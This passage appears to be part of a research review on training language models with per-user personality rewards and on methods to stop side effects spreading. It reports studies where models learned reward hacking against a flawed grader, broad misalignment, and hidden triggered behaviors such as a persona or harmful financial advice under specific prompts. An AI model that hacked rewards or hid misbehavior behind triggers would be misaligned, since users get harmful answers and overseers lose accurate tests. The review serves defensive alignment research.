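The case for keeping a model's core character the same for every user is strongest for facts and for refusing to help with serious harm. Few people would be better off if the model told them false things about medicine because their community believes them. The case is weakest for advice about how to live. Some questions are partly factual and partly moral, and for those a developer has to decide how much of its own outlook to impose.

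### The experiment on many rewards

None of these studies of core character trained one policy on many users' rewards. The run-time studies didn't change the model's weights, and Kutasov and colleagues trained toward a single character. In a report on using AI agents to fix alignment failures, Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Training on thousands of personal rewards would be a demanding case of this.

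The experiment that could test for reward-seeking, in which copies of one model are trained on rewards from different numbers of users, would also help show whether a core character survives personalization. The copies would have to start with a well-tested character, and one of them should train on a single pooled reward for comparison. At regular intervals, researchers would test the copies' honesty and refusals on questions that were never scored in training, using labels from training, new labels and no label. They would also record each copy's position on something like the Assistant Axis.

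Testing the model only without a label would reveal erosion but could miss separate characters. Testing a sample of labels might not be enough either. If training damaged the model's honesty for 20 users out of 1,000, a random sample of 50 users would have about a 35% chance of including none of those 20.

The researchers could then stop the personal rewards and continue with ordinary training. If the model became honest again when given no label, but not when given the labels under which it had failed, ordinary training would have repaired only the character that most tests examine.

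## Ways to keep a personal reward from spreading

A developer can try to keep the effects of a personal reward from spreading by checking the reward and the data before training, penalizing changes to the rest of the model during training, or preventing the reward from updating the shared weights. Researchers have mostly tested these methods one at a time, and none of the tests involved training one model on many users' rewards.

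### Auditing the reward

OpenAI found the source of ChatGPT's goblins by comparing the scores of answers to the same task with and without creature words. A developer can run the same audit before training starts. The starting model writes many answers to each prompt under the personality's system prompt, and the reward scores them. For a feature $f$, such as a mention of goblins, the developer then computes

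$$d_f=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar r(x,f)-\bar r(x,\neg f)\big].$$

Here $\bar r(x,f)$ is the average score of the answers to prompt $x$ that have the feature, and $\bar r(x,\neg f)$ is the average score of those without it. If $d_f$ is positive, training will probably make the feature more common.

Scoring answers takes far less compute than training on them, but someone has to choose which features to check. OpenAI checked for "goblin" because a researcher had happened to notice it. A developer could have a language model label subtler traits, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, but a long list produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit of 200 features that the reward ignores would flag about ten of them. Rare features also take many answers to measure. If one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, a sample of 50,000 contains only about five such answers. The lead can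 also change as the policy changes, so the developer has to repeat the audit during training.

If the audit finds a problem, the developer can discard the reward, as OpenAI did, or subtract $d_f$ from the score of every answer that has the feature. Subtracting brings the feature's average lead to zero and keeps the rest of the reward, but a policy that mentioned goblins to sound playful might mention imps instead.

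### Filtering reused answers

OpenAI also removed examples with creature words from its training data. A word filter is easy to apply, but it can discard good examples too, and most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found were legitimate.

Filtering removes more useful training data when most of the useful examples also contain the unwanted behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) studied datasets in which only 5% of the examples showed a wanted trait without an unwanted one. Models trained on that 5% alone learned much less of the wanted trait than models trained on a full set of clean examples. A provider would face this problem if nearly all of its playful answers were also flattering.

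A filter that removes most of the bad examples can also make the remaining problem harder to detect, because the rest may teach a behavior that appears only in similar contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

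A filter can't catch some traits because the training data contains no detectable sign of them. Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer Michael in German from number lists that contained no German words.

### Holding the default persona in place

The ordinary KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved under the training prompts. In the earlier model, the log-odds of a goblin are $a+b$ under the Nerdy prompt and $a$ elsewhere, so this penalty restrains the sum $a+b$. It limits the style the developer wants and does nothing to direct the change into $b$ rather than $a$. A penalty measured under the default prompt would restrain only $a$.

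Zhao and colleagues built such a penalty, which they call persona-preserving regularization. For supervised training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid s_{\mathrm{tr}},x)+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_\varnothing,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\varnothing,x)\big).$$

The first term trains the model to produce the behavior under the training prompt $s_{\mathrm{tr}}$. The second term compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy $\pi_0$ of the original model under the default prompt $s_\varnothing$, which has no added instructions.

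The method was tested on models trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a hard case because behavior learned under that prompt normally spreads widely. The table shows how often each behavior appeared.

| Model and behavior | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
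| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The penalty covered only the default prompt, but it also reduced the behavior under prompts it didn't cover, such as one for a noir detective. This fits the idea that these prompts share a default persona. However, Llama still hacked in about a quarter of its answers under other prompts.

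A simpler version saves the original model's answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data. It worked about as well, reducing Qwen's goblins under other prompts to 4.0%. The developer also doesn't have to run a second model during training.

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the two models in the KL term, so that it averages over the trained model's answers. Suppose the original model mentions goblins in 0.1% of default answers and the trained model does so in 40%. If we count only whether an answer mentions goblins, the supervised version of the penalty is 0.50 and the reversed version is 2.09. The reversed version gives a much larger penalty to behavior that the original model almost never showed, such as a newly discovered way to cheat.

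They tested this version on the programming tasks with the flawed grader. Accuracy in the table is the average over four system prompts.

| Training | Accuracy | Range of hacking rates across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Rewards only | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| Rewards with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Rewards with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| Rewards with persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

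Both penalties stopped the hacking, but only the persona-preserving one kept the gain in accuracy. This accuracy advantage is less certain than the drop in hacking, because it is about four points and accuracy under a single prompt had a standard deviation of up to six points.

The hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the policy from finding the exploit often enough to be rewarded for it. This helps when the goal is to prevent cheating, but the same penalty might keep the policy from discovering a personality it is supposed to learn. A playful style is probably common enough under a playful prompt for the policy to find it anyway. Nobody has tested the method on a personality reward in reinforcement learning.

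The penalty also preserves the default persona's faults. Applying it to GPT-5.5's default after the creature words were already in the training data would have preserved the goblin references. It also requires more compute, since the policy has to generate extra answers under the default prompt throughout training.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompt, then removes that instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

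They say this happens because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. In supervised training, the push on the log-odds of Spanish is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to Spanish. If the instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

The instruction has to describe the trait it is meant to contain. Tan and colleagues found that a similar sentence about writing code that didn't mention errors did nothing to prevent the broad misalignment caused by insecure code. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins, so it probably didn't keep them from appearing under other prompts.

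A general instruction can sometimes reduce side effects that nobody predicted. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced misalignment in three settings, although the models still learned the narrow behavior in the data. In one setting, the training answers only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those tastes made the model broadly misaligned, while popular ones didn't. Personalization may carry a similar risk, although, as in the Hitler experiment, the model learned the tastes as its own rather than as a user's.

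The evidence on inoculation in reinforcement learning is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' test, inoculation left a hacking rate of at least 23%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports much better results for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, which cheated almost every time with the added instruction and almost never without it. But that instruction contained a hint about the loophole, so removing it may also have removed information the models needed to cheat. In Zhao and colleagues' test, every problem named the function that the model could exploit, even without the instruction.

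Protection may also be weaker in reinforcement learning, because the policy writes its own answers. The push on the log-odds of a rewarded trait is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy shows the trait. An instruction that raises $p$ from 1% to 50% increases this push about 25-fold, because the policy now shows the trait often enough for the reward to reinforce it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has still reported applying the method to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

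Inoculation also leaves the trait in the model, and other prompts can bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another test, they inoculated a model against the Hitler persona with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona then rarely appeared without a system prompt, but it returned nearly every time under that instruction and sometimes under the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

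ChatGPT's users can write up to 5,000 characters of their own instructions, so some would come close to a trigger by accident. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on the model's own answers removed the misalignment under similar and opposite instructions, and reduced it from 21.6% to 11.6% under the exact training instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes replacing the instruction with a frozen adapter during training, so users have no trigger phrase to type.

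Dymkiewicz and colleagues' remedy is to show the model some good behavior without the inoculation instruction. They take the 5% of examples that are clean, repeat them until they make up a quarter of training, and place them under varied ordinary prompts. All other examples keep the instruction. In all six setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method made the unwanted trait appear less often under ordinary prompts than standard inoculation did. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

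With this method, labeling a clean example as bad did little damage, but labeling a bad example as clean made the unwanted trait spread much more. Developers should label an example clean only when they are confident that it is. Anyone who explicitly asks for the trait can also still get it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues were able to tie most of the trait to a password, which a provider could delete from users' requests, but this is of little use to a developer who wants the trait gone.

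### Separate adapters and merged weights

Giving each user an adapter, a small add-on to the frozen shared model, keeps rewards apart only if nobody later trains the shared model on answers produced with the adapters. Training the adapters also takes a lot of computation. Rezk and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning for each user takes orders of magnitude more than adapting the model's answers at run time. Cai and colleagues write that weights trained from scratch on a few choices overfit.

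Testing may cost even more. At 1,000 test answers per variant, a provider with seven presets needs 7,000 answers, while one with 1.2 billion personal adapters needs 1.2 trillion. Isolation also doesn't protect the person who uses the adapter. Zhao and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues' finding that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. If that happens in a personal adapter, the only person who sees the result is its user, who may like it.

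Training one adapter per preset is more practical. It would have kept the Nerdy reward's direct effects out of other users' models, although training the next model on reused answers could still have passed the goblin mentions on.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, train a separate policy for each preference and average their weights when a user arrives:

$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

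"Personalized Soups" trained six versions of a 7-billion-parameter model in three opposing pairs, which were simple and expert, brief and informative, and friendly and unfriendly. Averaging the weights of three models, one from each pair, can serve any of eight types of user. With ten such pairs, a provider would train 20 models instead of training for all 1,024 combinations.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won an average of 55.2% of their comparisons with other methods, while a single policy trained on all the preference combinations won 52.5%. With human raters, the merged models won 55.3% and the single policy won 58.7%. Merging therefore did about as well as joint training on these 50 test prompts, and it can accommodate new preferences without retraining the old policies.

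Merging only partly isolates the rewards. If each policy is the original model plus a change $\Delta_i$, the merged model contains $\sum_i w_i\Delta_i$, so a side effect of one reward reaches every user whose mix includes that policy. Suppose one policy raises the log-odds of a goblin appearing by 4, which makes goblins about 55 times as common when they are rare. In an equal mix with two policies that don't affect goblins, the log-odds would rise by 4/3 if they depended linearly on the weights, making goblins about four times as common.

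Real networks aren't linear, so a merged model can behave in ways that none of its parts do. Merging makes training cheaper, but the provider would still have to test every combination, which means 1,024 of them in the larger example.

### Choosing answers and retrieving examples

If a personal scorer only picks among finished answers, its errors can't reach other users, but they can still hurt the user it serves. If the shared model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and writes 16 candidates, there is a 15% chance that at least one is harmful. A scorer that prefers harmful answers would therefore give the user one 15% of the time. A shared safety check can discard harmful candidates before the personal scorer sees them. Writing 16 answers takes about 16 times the computation of writing one, and Rezk and colleagues consider the method too slow for personalized text.

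Retrieved examples avoid most of this overhead. In Rezk and colleagues' title-writing test with a 7-billion-parameter model, even randomly chosen examples of the author's preferences gave a word overlap of 47.4, compared with 46.0 for the best personalized reward. Adding more examples continued to help the larger models.

A provider can store a user's preferences as examples to put in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The user can then delete an example, and the provider only has to maintain and test one set of weights. The provider still has to test the model with examples in the prompt, because the memory profiles that Jain and colleagues studied made several models more agreeable without any training.

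### Safety limits that apply to everyone

A developer who does train shared weights on personal rewards can subtract the same safety penalty from all of them:

$$r(x,y)=r_u(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y).$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user's reward scores the rule-breaking answer one point above the alternative, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 3, the best policy breaks the rule in about 2% of answers. But if another user's reward scores that answer four points higher than the alternative, the best policy breaks the rule about 88% of the time, so the developer also has to cap how many points a personal reward can contribute.

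Another option is to limit how often the policy may break the rule. The limit has to hold for each personality or group of users separately. With a 2% limit averaged over all users, 2% of users could get a rule-breaking answer every time if the rest never got one. Lu and Jiang's COVER has a similar weakness, because it raises the weight of an objective that does badly on average. All these methods also depend on a scorer that recognizes violations, and Williams and colleagues' veto model often missed subtle manipulation.

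Activation capping can add a limit after training, but it may also suppress the personality.

Someone also has to decide which rules users can't change. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI first, then outside developers, then users. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the guidelines, but only within boundaries set by OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 and kept such firm boundaries.

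OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't train models to decide for themselves which instructions to obey because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This leaves room for users whose values differ from the default, though OpenAI still sets the boundaries. Researchers outside the companies have also proposed limits, including a 2023 policy framework for personalized feedback by Kirk and colleagues, which Jang and colleagues cite.

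Such rules govern what users may ask for, but they don't prevent training from changing something nobody asked to change, as when training models to be warmer made them less accurate. To enforce a rule, the developer has to test whether the trained model follows it under each personality.

### What confinement hides

Zhao and colleagues also added their penalty to the experiment in which Llama learned to give risky financial advice under a fixed trigger, such as a session number. Averaged over the four triggers, the penalty reduced the rate of harmful answers under other prompts from 42% to 3%, while the rate under the trigger stayed at about 62%.

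Confinement is still worthwhile. If the trigger were a personality that produced 2.5% of all answers, as Nerdy did, and the model responded to everyone else's prompts as it did to the other test prompts, harmful answers would fall from 42% of the total to less than 5%. But the penalty would also hide a problem that almost any test of the default model would otherwise reveal. The default model would look nearly normal while users of one personality got harmful answers most of the time.

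Repairing the model afterwards can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behavior. Misalignment almost vanished in ordinary tests but was ten times as common, though still only 0.41%, when a system prompt asked for answers in a code format. The repair had therefore removed most of the problem, but an ordinary test could easily have missed the rest.

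A developer who confines a personality should therefore test the trained model under several conditions:

| Test condition | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| No personality | Behavior that has spread to everyone |
| The exact personality prompt used in training | Harm confined to that personality |
| Rewordings and opposites of that prompt | Accidental triggers |
| The personality with subjects and formats from its training data | Harm tied to the training examples |
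| The personality with memory and custom instructions | Problems that appear only in combination |

The developer should run the same tests on the model from before personality training. If that version agreed with users' mistakes 15% of the time under the Friendly prompt and the trained version does so 25% of the time, the prompt alone can't explain the increase. Detecting that change with 80% probability takes about 250 answers from each version. Testing both versions on seven presets therefore takes 3,500 answers for one trait under one condition. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 91,000. For rare failures, 300 answers without a violation only show that the true rate is probably below 1%.

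These numbers are manageable for presets but not for millions of personal rewards. A provider could use a reward audit to decide whom to test first. If the rewards come from a factorized model, the lead that user $u$'s reward gives a flattering answer $y_f$ over an honest one $y_h$ is

$$\sum_k w_{u,k}\big(\phi_k(x,y_f)-\phi_k(x,y_h)\big).$$

The shared functions $\phi_k$ only have to score each pair of answers once. Ranking a million users by how strongly their rewards favor flattery then takes simple arithmetic, and the provider can test the policy on the users at the top, whom a random sample might miss entirely. The ranking depends on how well the model estimates each user's weights, and it won't reveal harm that no reward favors.
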